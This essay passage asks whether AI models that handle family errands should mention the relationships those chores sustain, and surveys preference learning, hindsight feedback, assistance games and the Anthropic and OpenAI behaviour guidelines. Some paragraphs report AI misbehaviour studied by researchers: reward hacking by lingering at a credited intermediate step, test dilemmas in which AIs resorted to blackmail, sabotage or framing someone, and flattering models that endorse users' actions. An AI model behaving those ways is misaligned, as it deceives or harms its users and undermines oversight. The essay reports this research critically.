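Companies no longer rely only on human comparisons. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, developers give the model examples of good answers, train it on preferences, and then train it on tasks whose results software can check, such as maths problems. Some now train several specialist models and combine their skills in one final model. AI systems also make many of the comparisons that people used to make, though the mix of human and AI judgements behind the leading models isn't public.

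Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data is more consistent but more biased. An AI rater that tends to overlook the grandmother may therefore overlook her nearly every time, whereas some human raters might think of her. Automatic checks have a similar gap. Software can confirm that the pharmacy accepted the refill, but checking whether the two people were still close would be much harder.

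Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers to a particular request. Lambert gives one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, with ten criteria that range from including exactly five artefacts to conveying a sense of mystery. A rubric for the refill would probably cover the right medicine, the right pharmacy and the collection date. It would include the conversation only if its author, who is often another AI, thought of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied the same omission, but it is easier to spot in a rubric because a person can read the list.

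Documents that set out how an assistant should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, could also mention relationships. Lambert cautions that outsiders don't know how much effort companies put into making their models follow these documents. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes learning from preferences as the dominant technical approach, and criticises current methods for treating preferences as uniform and unchanging.

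### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that better data wouldn't be enough, because preferences carry too little information to represent what people value. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. For example, two grandsons might both prefer to ring their grandmother about her tablets rather than leave it to an assistant, one because he enjoys talking to her and the other because he doesn't trust software with her medicines. They make the same choice today, but if the assistant proves reliable for a year, the second will probably be glad to delegate, while the first may still want to call.

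Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single score can always represent people's values. Someone choosing between a job abroad and living near an ageing parent may be unable to say that either is better, or that the two are equally good. They accept that scores can work for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against price. The refill looks like such a task, so the conversation is easy to leave out.

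They propose training an assistant to meet standards that the people affected would negotiate and agree on for a good assistant. Such an assistant would recognise that it might be wrong about what the user wants, and would leave hard choices to the user. It would sometimes put the user's values above an immediate request, and it would respect other people's values too. In their view, current training already does some of this, because raters who judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless are applying a standard, not just reporting what they would like for themselves.

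A defender of preference learning can reply that preferences can cover more than output. The grandson can prefer "she gets her tablets and hears from me" to "she gets her tablets". A detailed enough model could score a whole year of events, including who made each call and how, and weigh the grandmother's preferences as well as his.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such models are possible but point out that they are harder to learn. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may prefer apples. But under a model flexible enough to score whole sequences, the purchases could also reflect a preference for exactly those items in that order. A year of calls about tablets would be similarly ambiguous, since the grandson may have enjoyed the calls, distrusted software or never thought to stop.

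The reply solves the problem of what the rater doesn't see, as long as raters see the conversation as well as the refill. It can also deal with the grandmother's absence if developers find out what she wants instead of guessing. Losses that build up slowly are harder because, although a rich model can represent them, it needs evidence covering months of someone's life, which comparisons of single answers don't provide.

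The reply doesn't settle what to do about hurried choices or changing wants. Even if a model accurately described what the grandson wants on a busy Tuesday, on a quiet Sunday and a year later, someone would still have to decide which of these wants the assistant should act on. He may have a preference about that, for example that the assistant follow his Sunday judgement, but that preference can also be hasty or change.

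A richer score can also create problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a system can go badly wrong if its score gives even a little credit to a step towards a goal. In the paper's example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but only rarely. If waiting at an earlier step earns a small reward every time, the system can score higher by staying there permanently. An assistant that earned a little credit for every suggestion to ring Grandma might likewise keep suggesting it, whether or not anyone rang.

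Standards for a good assistant would also cause problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and a rule that good grandchildren ring their grandmothers resembles a rule that good wives write the Christmas cards. *Position* (2026) rejects negotiated standards in favour of a fixed minimum that would rule out many preferences people actually have. A call about tablets seems unlikely to be important enough to belong in that minimum.

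Applying even a well-chosen standard would require information about particular people. The standard might require an assistant to consider the user's relatives, but it couldn't show whether this grandmother looked forward to the calls or put up with them because she needed her tablets. Someone would still have to learn her preferences, perhaps by asking her.

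## What would preference learning need to capture that value?

Asking the grandmother is one way to get information that a comparison of two answers doesn't contain, and researchers have proposed several others. Each needs data that is harder to collect than a quick rating, and most also change the objective the assistant learns to pursue.

### Scoring who did what

The most direct remedy is to change what raters compare. Instead of two texts to the grandmother, they would see two accounts of the whole errand, including who rang whom. The score could then have separate parts:

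*score of an errand = value of the output + value of the time saved + value of the contact*

The conversation no longer cancels out, because only one of the two accounts includes it. Raters could also consider ways of dividing the errand. For example, the assistant could wait on hold with the pharmacy and leave the grandson to call his grandmother with the news. He would save 25 of his 40 minutes and still talk to her.

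Developers have some practice at scoring how a task is done. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems. A reward model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. But a step in a solution matters because it leads to the right answer, so the answer provides a check on the labels. The refill provides no similar check on a rater's score for the conversation, since the tablets arrive however the conversation goes.

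Raters would also need to know something about the family, which makes each comparison slower and more expensive. After training, the assistant might not be able to tell whether the grandson rang.

### Ratings given weeks later

Another remedy is to judge the assistant by what happens after the conversation ends. The objective then adds up benefits and losses over time:

*value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

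Here r₀ is the benefit in the first week, r₁ the benefit in the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each later week counts. Suppose delegating the refill is worth 2 points now but loses the family 0.1 points in each of the next 52 weeks, as they get out of the habit of talking. If γ is 0.5, the later losses add up to only 0.1, so delegation is worth 1.9 points. If γ is 0.99, they add up to about 4, so delegation is worth about −2. Developers would have to choose γ, and they can't determine the right value from late ratings alone.

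Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so *RLHS* simulates them. A language model plays a customer who talks to a shopping chatbot, decides what to buy and finds out whether the item meets their needs. Only then does a judge, also a language model, compare the chatbot's answers. The simulator works out the outcome without relying on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its score by making the customer too optimistic. The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people:

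| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. This is good evidence that a system trained on immediate satisfaction can learn to inflate it. However, the researchers gave each shopper a requirement that is easy to check, such as a screen with 8K resolution. To simulate the refill, a language model would have to guess whether this grandmother misses the calls. Any tendency the model had to overlook her would carry over into the simulated hindsight.

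*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares people's ratings before and after real events. Its browser extension, BITE, prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away and again when a related email arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. But the evidence is weak, because there were only eight participants and trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Most of the conversations were also about homework.

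BITE's trigger would also miss the grandson's loss. An email from the pharmacy might prompt him to rate the refill again, and he would probably still be pleased with it, but no email would prompt him to notice that he and his grandmother haven't spoken since March. A question every month or two would be more likely to reveal the loss.

It is hard to know how long to wait before asking people for feedback. Zhao and colleagues surveyed their participants again two weeks after the experiment. People who had given up AI for a fortnight felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group, though neither difference had been clear when the experiment ended. Fewer people answered this last survey, so the result is less certain, but an assistant judged only on the earlier answers would have received no feedback about either effect.

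A much easier substitute is to ask raters to imagine the future. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had expert raters rank replies to people seeking advice and, for one question, imagine the person following the advice consistently for the next few months. This encourages raters to think beyond their first reaction, but it still relies on their guesses.

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues) describes three kinds of longer-term signal. The first, which takes the fewest resources, scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. The second takes more resources and uses a model trained to predict how things will turn out from the first part of a conversation. The third takes the most and compares whole histories by how they ended, for instance in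 clarity or regret. Researchers would still have to check that the reply scores predict how people fare. Comparing whole histories avoids having to credit or blame particular replies, but someone has to collect the outcomes over time. Over several months, a poor outcome may also have little to do with the assistant. If the grandson says in June that he feels out of touch with his family, the cause could be the refill, any of 300 other tasks, or a new job.

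Follow-ups can also mislead about cause and effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week chatbot study in which people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the conditions the researchers assigned made no significant difference. People who were already struggling may have used it more. To learn what delegation does to a family, a company could ask for volunteers and let the assistant handle the refill only in randomly chosen months. That would be slow, and some families would understandably refuse.

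### Whose ratings count?

Late ratings from the grandson would still leave out his grandmother. Suppose she rates the errand too, and her ratings get a weight *w*, where 1 means that they count as much as his. In the invented scores for the refill, full delegation is worth 2 points to him and nothing to her, while a call is worth 1.5 points to each of them:

*full delegation = 2, call = 1.5 + 1.5w*

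The call scores higher if *w* is more than a third. So even if the assistant gave its own user much more weight than everyone else, her view could change what it should do. Her view could also confirm his choice, because if she found the calls a nuisance, full delegation would be better at any weight.

Bakker and colleagues tried something similar with small groups in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They trained a reward model to predict how much each member would agree with a statement on a divisive question, then combined the predictions to choose statements that the group as a whole would accept. When they secretly left some members' opinions out, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. Their participants had all signed up, though, while the grandmother would have to answer questions about a system she doesn't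 use.

Anderson and colleagues suggest limiting harm to other people, so an assistant could serve its user as long as nobody else lost more than a fixed amount. Developers wouldn't need to decide how many minutes of the grandson's time are worth one conversation to his grandmother, but they would have to set the limit and would still need to find out what she was losing.

Feedback from more people also exposes disagreement. Nicole, one of the mothers Hong and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan, asked of a shared device, "who should it listen to?" In another family, Brandon capped the water heater at 42°C to avoid waste, but his wife, Ashley, turned it up to 50°C for her winter showers, and he kept turning it back. Averaging their preferences to 46°C might have annoyed them both.

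Giving everyone a say doesn't help much if some people can't use the controls. Heather had to change the air-conditioning schedule through her husband's phone. Megan's voice assistant often ignored her, so she asked her eight-year-old son, Henry, to repeat her commands. A system that learned from those commands could mistake Megan's wishes for Henry's. Hong and colleagues suggest that devices show whose comfort a setting serves and who last changed it, and that families reconfirm their settings from time to time. These measures wouldn't settle the argument about the water heater, but they would put Ashley's objection on record.

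### What do existing habits show?

Some evidence of people's preferences exists before anyone rates anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot finds an intact vase in a room that people often walk through, they have probably been taking care not to knock it over. The algorithm works backwards from the room's current state to the preferences that would have made people likely to leave it that way. In small simulated environments, it could infer both what to avoid damaging and how people liked things arranged.

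A similar calculation could use the grandson's habits. Suppose that, before looking at his history, the assistant puts the chance that the contact matters at 30 percent. For two years the pharmacy has offered to text his grandmother directly, but he has kept ringing her. Suppose 90 percent of grandsons who value the contact would do that, as would 40 percent of those who don't, out of inertia. Then:

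*chance that contact matters = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 49%*

If the pharmacy had never offered the texts, he would have had to ring her anyway and the chance would stay at 30 percent. A habit is evidence of what someone values only if they could have done something else. This seriously limits what habits can show about housework, because many women kept up kin work when nobody else in the family would do it. Similarly, the usual setting on Brandon and Ashley's water heater doesn't show that the family likes 42°C water, because Ashley got tired of arguing and now turns it up herself before each shower.

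After deployment, an assistant could go on learning which tasks each user keeps. Its objective would then be a score that depends on the user, rather than one score for everybody. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) shows why that could matter. It used records of past conversations with a health-coaching assistant to estimate how well different ways of running the assistant would have worked. Using software tools at every opportunity got the best overall score. But compared with never using them, it raised estimated satisfaction by about half a standard deviation for one type of user and lowered it by 1.4 standard deviations for another. These are rough estimates, and health coaching is very different from family errands.

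A personal model would also be trained on incomplete data, because it would include the tasks a person hands over to the assistant but might not include the ones they keep. Even if the data showed that the grandson always rings his grandmother himself, it wouldn't show why. New users would have no history, and the users with the longest histories might already have lost habits they once valued.

### Asking people what they value

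An assistant could also ask people for their reasons. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to divisive questions, including one from a girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to and summarised each answer on a card. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", which shows the values people think should guide an AI in each situation. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented by the process.

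In the grandson's case, a card might record that he listens for whether his grandmother sounds tired and gives her a chance to mention things she wouldn't put in a text. The card would distinguish him from someone who rings only because he distrusts the software, and it could guide the assistant on a new task, such as arranging her lift to hospital. Training would then reward answers that serve this value, even if he had never chosen between those answers.

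Klingefjord and colleagues built the graph but didn't train an assistant on it, so their study shows that people accepted the process, not that it would make an assistant behave better. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by some of the same researchers and others, argues more broadly for "thick" models of value, which would separate lasting values from passing wants. The interviews take time, and people may describe the values they wish they had. If a grandson says he treasures the calls but has rung twice in a year, the assistant has conflicting evidence about what he values.

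### When is a question worth asking?

Assistance games offer a way to use such conflicting evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with probabilities for what the person might want and updates them from what the person says and does. Unlike an assistant given a score to maximise by a standard reward model, the machine remains uncertain about the right score, so it can gain by asking.

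Suppose full delegation is worth 2 points whether or not the contact matters. Prompting a call is worth 3 points if it matters and nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that it matters and *c* is the cost of asking, and the grandson answers accurately, then:

*value of asking first = 3p + 2(1 − p) − c = 2 + p − c*

Without asking, full delegation is the better guess as long as *p* is below two-thirds, and it is worth 2. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if *c* is less than *p*:

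| | 30% chance that contact matters | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Handle everything without asking | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt a call without asking | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Ask first, before subtracting the cost | 2.3 | 2.05 |
| Highest cost worth paying | 0.3 | 0.05 |

If the 40 minutes that delegation saves are worth 2 points, then 0.3 points is six minutes of the grandson's time and 0.05 points is one minute. He could answer in a few seconds, but being interrupted is a bigger burden than the time it takes to answer, and at 5 percent, 19 out of 20 questions would change nothing. Asking is worth more if the assistant remembers the answer. If the answer holds for 12 monthly refills, asking once is worth up to 0.6 points even at 5 percent.

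The calculation also depends on whose welfare counts. Half of the 3 points are the grandmother's. If the assistant counted only the grandson's 1.5 points, no answer could make the call better than full delegation, so the assistant would never have a reason to ask.

Inaccurate answers reduce the benefit of asking. Suppose that when the contact doesn't matter, the grandson still says it does one time in five, because he feels he ought to. If the assistant always believes him, asking gains only 0.02 points at 30 percent and loses 0.33 points at 5 percent, before counting the interruption. The assistant's wording could therefore determine whether the question is worth asking.

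Assistance games are difficult to solve because the machine has to consider many possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan in advance. The assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish, even though there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each builder had one plan, whereas a family's members may want different things. The machine also needs a realistic account of how people's choices, including hurried ones, reflect their wishes.

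### How much should an assistant know about a family?

Most of these remedies work better with more information, including call records, messages and calendars. BITE shows how a company could limit what it collects. It keeps the browsing record on the user's computer and shares only the part between the chatbot's answer and the later event, if the user agrees each time. Even so, one participant described the research as "a bit personal".

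Consent is harder when the data concern a relationship. The grandson can agree to share his call records, but they also show whom his grandmother talks to and how often. An assistant could infer that he is avoiding his father, or that two sisters have fallen out, without being told. That information would be valuable to advertisers. Keeping it on his phone would protect it from the company but not from a partner who picks up the phone.

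Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term measurement could lead to surveillance, and propose that companies collect only a few signals, from people who opt in. They also point out that companies already optimise for measures such as how much people use a product, and that this can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't justify collecting everything that might help. A single remembered answer, such as "I like to ring her myself", reveals much less than a year of call records and may be nearly as useful.

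### Will the lesson carry over to other chores?

Nobody can collect ratings for every errand in every family, so an assistant would have to apply what it learned from some tasks to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. It reports tests of Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could get its way through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more examples it fell to about 1 percent.

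A dataset one twenty-eighth the size produced the same improvement. In it, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on that advice also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution.

Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for another Anthropic team seven months later, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That makes it harder to tell whether a model acts on a reason or has only learned to repeat it.

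The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found a method that carried over well in particular tests on older models, while Lindsey describes how such training often turns out. Their results suggest that explaining why the grandmother's calls might matter would work better than thousands of examples in which an assistant suggests ringing her. But the right way to handle a chore depends on the people involved, unlike blackmail, which is wrong in nearly every case. An assistant could apply a lesson about relationships too widely and ask about sentimental value in tasks that rarely have any, such as filing a tax return.

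A useful test would be to train an assistant on family errands and then give it quite different tasks, such as answering a colleague's question or arranging to borrow a neighbour's ladder. The test should also include many tasks the assistant should complete without comment, because an assistant that brought up relationships every time would catch every case that mattered but be too annoying to use.

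## Should an assistant raise the question, and how?

When an assistant can tell that an errand probably matters to a relationship, it still has to decide whether to say so. When the grandson asks for the refill, it could raise this with him, or it could call the pharmacy without comment. Two people could agree on everything about his grandmother and still disagree about which is better.

### The case for speaking up

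The remark can be brief and needn't delay the refill. After the call, the assistant might write, "The tablets will be ready on Thursday and I've texted her. Next time I can leave that part to you, if you'd like to ring her." The grandson may be glad of the reminder if he hadn't thought about the conversation he was losing, and otherwise he can ignore it.

This argument depends on people overlooking such losses fairly often, and there is little evidence that they do. Few of Zhao's participants described any displacement, though they couldn't have reported any they hadn't noticed.

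The grandmother's interest is another reason for the assistant to speak up. The grandson is entitled to decide how he spends his afternoon, but she loses something too if he stops calling. This doesn't give her a right to a monthly phone call, since he could have stopped calling without any assistant. Her interest seems strong enough to justify one sentence from the assistant, but much too weak to justify refusing the errand or slowing it down.

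People on this side can also argue that staying silent isn't neutral. A company that puts a "text the result" button next to every completed call has made texting a little easier than ringing. On this view, an assistant that mentions ringing only corrects a bias its designers built in.

### The case for doing as he asked

The grandson is an adult, and his family is his own business. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends following instructions partly on these grounds. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality "at a very broad level". An assistant can mention ringing his grandmother without disobeying him, so the argument doesn't rule that out. But an assistant that made the same remark to millions of people would spread one company's idea of how families should behave.

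The assistant also knows very little about the user and their grandmother. A friend who asked "When did you last ring your gran?" would probably know whether the two were having lunch on Sunday.

Whether a remark is welcome also depends on who makes it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that people judge an AI partly by the social role it fills. They imagine a lonely user whose chatbot refuses to discuss personal matters. The refusal seems wrong if the chatbot screens people for mental health problems, but reasonable if it teaches maths. By the same reasoning, someone who uses an assistant as a clerk may find a comment about his grandmother as odd as he would from a bank teller, but he might not if he has spent an hour asking the assistant for advice about her.

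Defenders of speaking up have a good reply to the objection that the assistant knows too little. Even if it doesn't know whether the call matters, it can offer the grandson a choice without assuming anything, and he can supply the missing facts. But it would still have to decide which errands to comment on, and that requires some of the knowledge it lacks.

The risk of pressing women to keep these jobs is harder to address, and treating men and women identically wouldn't remove it. Suppose a wife makes 40 requests a month about family matters, her husband makes 10, and the assistant comments on one in five. She gets eight reminders that these jobs mean something, and he gets two. If he makes no requests, he gets none. Because advertisers and relatives have spent a century telling women that chores are a form of love, she may hear each reminder as a reproach.

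Staying silent has a similar problem, though. If the assistant just writes the cards to her husband's family, she still has to remember to ask for them, and he still doesn't take part. The best reply for those who favour speaking up is therefore that the assistant could make a different remark, offering to pass his relatives' birthdays to him. This would lighten her load without telling her that she ought to enjoy the task.

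### Unwanted remarks

An assistant that is usually right about which errands matter can still make mostly useless remarks. Suppose that in 50 of every 1,000 errands, the user would be glad of one. The assistant spots 40 of these, but it also comments on some of the other 950:

| Share of ordinary errands it comments on | Welcome remarks | Unwelcome remarks | Share of remarks that are unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|
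| 10% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 2% | 40 | 19 | 32% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever most errands are ordinary. An assistant therefore does more to make its remarks worth reading by keeping quiet about tax forms and parking permits than by catching the last ten cases. A user who finds seven in ten remarks pointless will probably stop reading them, including the 40 good ones.

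Designers sometimes slow people down on purpose with cognitive forcing functions, features that make users think before they accept an AI's suggestion, for example by having them give their own answer first. Wheeler and colleagues cite research showing that these features reduce overreliance on AI but make it less convenient or satisfying to use. They also cite evidence that explanations can make people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making their decisions more accurate, so a longer message wouldn't necessarily help the grandson think.

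That research concerns advice that can be wrong, so a pause clearly helps when it leads someone to reject a bad recommendation. The refill has no right answer, because the grandson might think for a minute and still reasonably send the text. The annoyance would probably carry over to family errands, but it is much less certain that the benefit would.

### A football match and a birthday party

The assistant could also become better at thinking about relationships, as Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international relations, and Avni Patel Thompson propose in Pearls and Irritations' *Why agreeable AI could weaken human connection*. They imagine a parent whose daughter has a football match from 3:30 to 4:30 on Saturday and a friend's birthday party from 3 to 5. They expect ChatGPT or Claude to choose the match, because her teammates are counting on her, and perhaps to suggest stopping in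 at the party before or after. In their view, that answer ignores the family's relational commitments, which depend on its identity, experience and culture.

The example doesn't quite show this, because "Her teammates are counting on her" is already a reason about relationships. The assistant lacks information, such as whether the team has three substitutes, or whether the birthday girl is the only friend the daughter has made since she changed schools. The parent knows these things and the daughter knows more, so a good assistant would ask a question or two before choosing. It could also help with the logistics. If the pitch is ten minutes from the party, the daughter could go to the party in her football kit for 20 minutes before the match and another 20 after it.

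Slaughter and Patel Thompson are more persuasive about what happens next. Suppose the daughter plays in the match and the other family feels slighted. The parent should probably apologise, but an agreeable assistant is likely to say that the decision was fine. Slaughter and Patel Thompson cite a Stanford study of 11 AI models and 2,405 participants, in which the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Even one conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Participants also preferred the flattery, so companies have little commercial reason to remove it.

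This is good evidence that an assistant's advice can damage a relationship. It doesn't show that an assistant should volunteer advice, because the parent in the example asks whether the decision was right, and an assistant that answers honestly when asked isn't interfering. The grandson only wanted tablets, not advice.

Slaughter and Patel Thompson want researchers to collect data on how people reason about relationships and to build benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. But a benchmark needs correct answers, and they say the right choice between the match and the party varies from family to family. A test could instead check whether the assistant asks about the facts that would change the answer and stops once it has them.

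They also say that AIs would ideally refuse questions that require relational reasoning, so that people would rely on one another, but that it is too late for this. Even if it weren't too late, refusal would be hardest on people who have nobody else to ask.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's assistant to consider a user's deeper goals and long-term well-being as well as the immediate request. It also asks the assistant to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and counts "various forms of paternalism and moralizing" as disrespectful. It regards honesty and encouraging genuine connection as part of real care.

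Anthropic's test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine. It is different if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that this reliance is against their interests. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

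This test covers the refill. The reliance is acceptable if the grandson would be happy, on reflection, to have handed the task over. But Claude can't observe that reflection, and the test's examples are about code and emotional support, so they are little help with an errand.

Another example in the constitution is closer to this case. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Telling the grandson that he could ring his grandmother himself seems similar, except that many grandsons would not welcome the suggestion, whereas nearly every programmer wants to hear about a bug.

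Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to care about people other than its user. In a negotiation, for example, they want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. An assistant that treated the grandmother this way would write her a kind and accurate text, but it wouldn't argue on her behalf for more phone calls.

They are also wary of fixed rules. They warn that if developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule that it must always suggest ringing a relative could go wrong in the same way.

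OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as one reason that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The two values most relevant here are care and supporting human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social norms.

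A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), describes the new principles in more detail. If a request conflicts with the user's wish to learn a skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing the task over and working on it together. It should encourage contact with other people where that fits the user's goals, and shouldn't replace relationships. It also mustn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

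In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Starting the order right away would ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would give that request too much weight. In the recommended reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as "a decision the user has already made". This is a sensible middle position, since it lets an assistant make a remark about the grandmother but not leave the text unsent because it expects the grandson to regret it.

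Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are easy cases, which don't teach a model what to do in difficult ones. The lava cake is a fair illustration, because the user had already said what they wanted, whereas the grandson has never said anything about his calls. The angry email is closer to the grandson's case, but many people have regretted sending one, so a model can predict the risk without any information about the sender.

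Both documents have principles that cover more than emotional dependence. Anthropic's test of reflection applies to any task, and OpenAI's value of care includes people who depend on a task's result, which would include the grandmother. But their examples of reliance and second thoughts concern code, emotional support, new skills, a dessert and an angry email. None is a chore that people value for the contact it brings, so an assistant would have to infer that the principles apply.

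OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Such benchmarks would not flag the grandson, because he isn't attached to the assistant. Written guidance is also only a statement of intent. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and has asked the public where they disagree with its balance.

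### Six ways to handle a request

An assistant has more options than speaking up or keeping quiet. The table applies six of them to a tax form, a birthday message to a parent and a week of family dinners:

| What the assistant does | Tax form | Birthday message | Family meal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task silently | Fills in the form for the user to check | Writes the message and sends it | Picks seven dinners and orders the food |
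| Completes it and mentions an option | Has nothing useful to add | Writes a draft and suggests adding a shared memory | Plans the week and says the children could choose a night |
| Asks once and remembers | Asks a pointless question | Asks whether the user likes to write family messages personally | Asks who should have a say in the dinners |
| Does only the drudgery | Does nearly the whole job | Remembers the date and finds a photo, but leaves the words | Checks the cupboards and writes the shopping list, but leaves the choice of dishes |
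| Makes shared work easier | Collects both partners' papers in one place | Invites brothers and sisters to add a line | Lets each person pick a dinner |
| Follows the user's standing list | Finds no entry and completes the form | Finds "I write to Mum myself" and leaves the words | Finds "We cook together on Saturdays" and plans the other six days |

For the tax form, the assistant clearly shouldn't raise the question, though it should ask the user to check the figures. A few couples may enjoy doing their taxes together, but they can say so, and asking every user would annoy many people.

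The case for raising the question is strongest with the birthday message. Wei's participants objected fairly strongly to a friend getting AI help with a birthday card, and a parent may well feel the same. Senders lose something too, as Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people who published text that an AI had written for them felt less that it was their own. Leaving the words to the user protects most of what matters, but it doesn't help a son who has stared at a blank card for 20 minutes and needs a first sentence.

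If he asks for a full draft, the assistant should write one. It can then suggest adding something only he would know, such as the time his mother reversed the caravan into a pond. The suggestion is unusually easy to accept because it is ordinary writing advice. It improves the message and makes it more his own, without commenting on what he owes his mother.

Birthdays come every year, so the assistant can ask about the birthday message once and reuse the answer. The risk is that it records more than the user said. If he writes his mother's card himself one year, that may only mean he had a free evening. Under the new Model Spec, according to 日本時事新聞, the model should keep what a user has said separate from what it has inferred. Answers also go out of date, so the assistant could ask again after a year or two, or after the user starts handling such messages differently.

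The meal plan is harder because people find different parts of it burdensome. One mother enjoys choosing the dishes but finds the shopping list a chore. Another would happily cook anything if someone else decided what. An assistant that guesses wrong will take over the part a mother enjoys and leave her the chore. She can prevent this by saying which part she wants to keep.

Sharing looks most promising here. Each person picks a dinner, so the children get some say and the mother has fewer decisions to make. But if she has to remind the teenager who never replies, the assistant has given her another job. The assistant should send the reminders itself, and if there is still no answer by Thursday evening, it should pick that dinner.

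A standing list gives the user the most control. In a 2025 Pew survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, most American adults said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Wheeler's paper opens with an invented user, Maya, who taps to approve four tasks her AI agent has finished, including a cheaper flight for her sister's wedding. When the agent offers to write up her therapy journal, she hesitates, partly because it feels like something she was meant to do herself. She could add the journal to her list and not have to consider the offer again.

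The list also lets choices people made when they had time to think guide them when they are in a hurry. If the grandson has written "I ring Gran about her tablets" and then asks the assistant to text her instead on a busy Tuesday, the assistant can ask whether he means to make an exception, as with the lava cake. This question is much better justified than one based on a guess, because he wrote the reminder himself.

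A list is limited to what people think to put on it, so someone who never noticed that the pharmacy run kept him in touch with his grandmother won't list it. As Daminger noted, keeping an assistant up to date is also work, and the mother could easily end up doing it.

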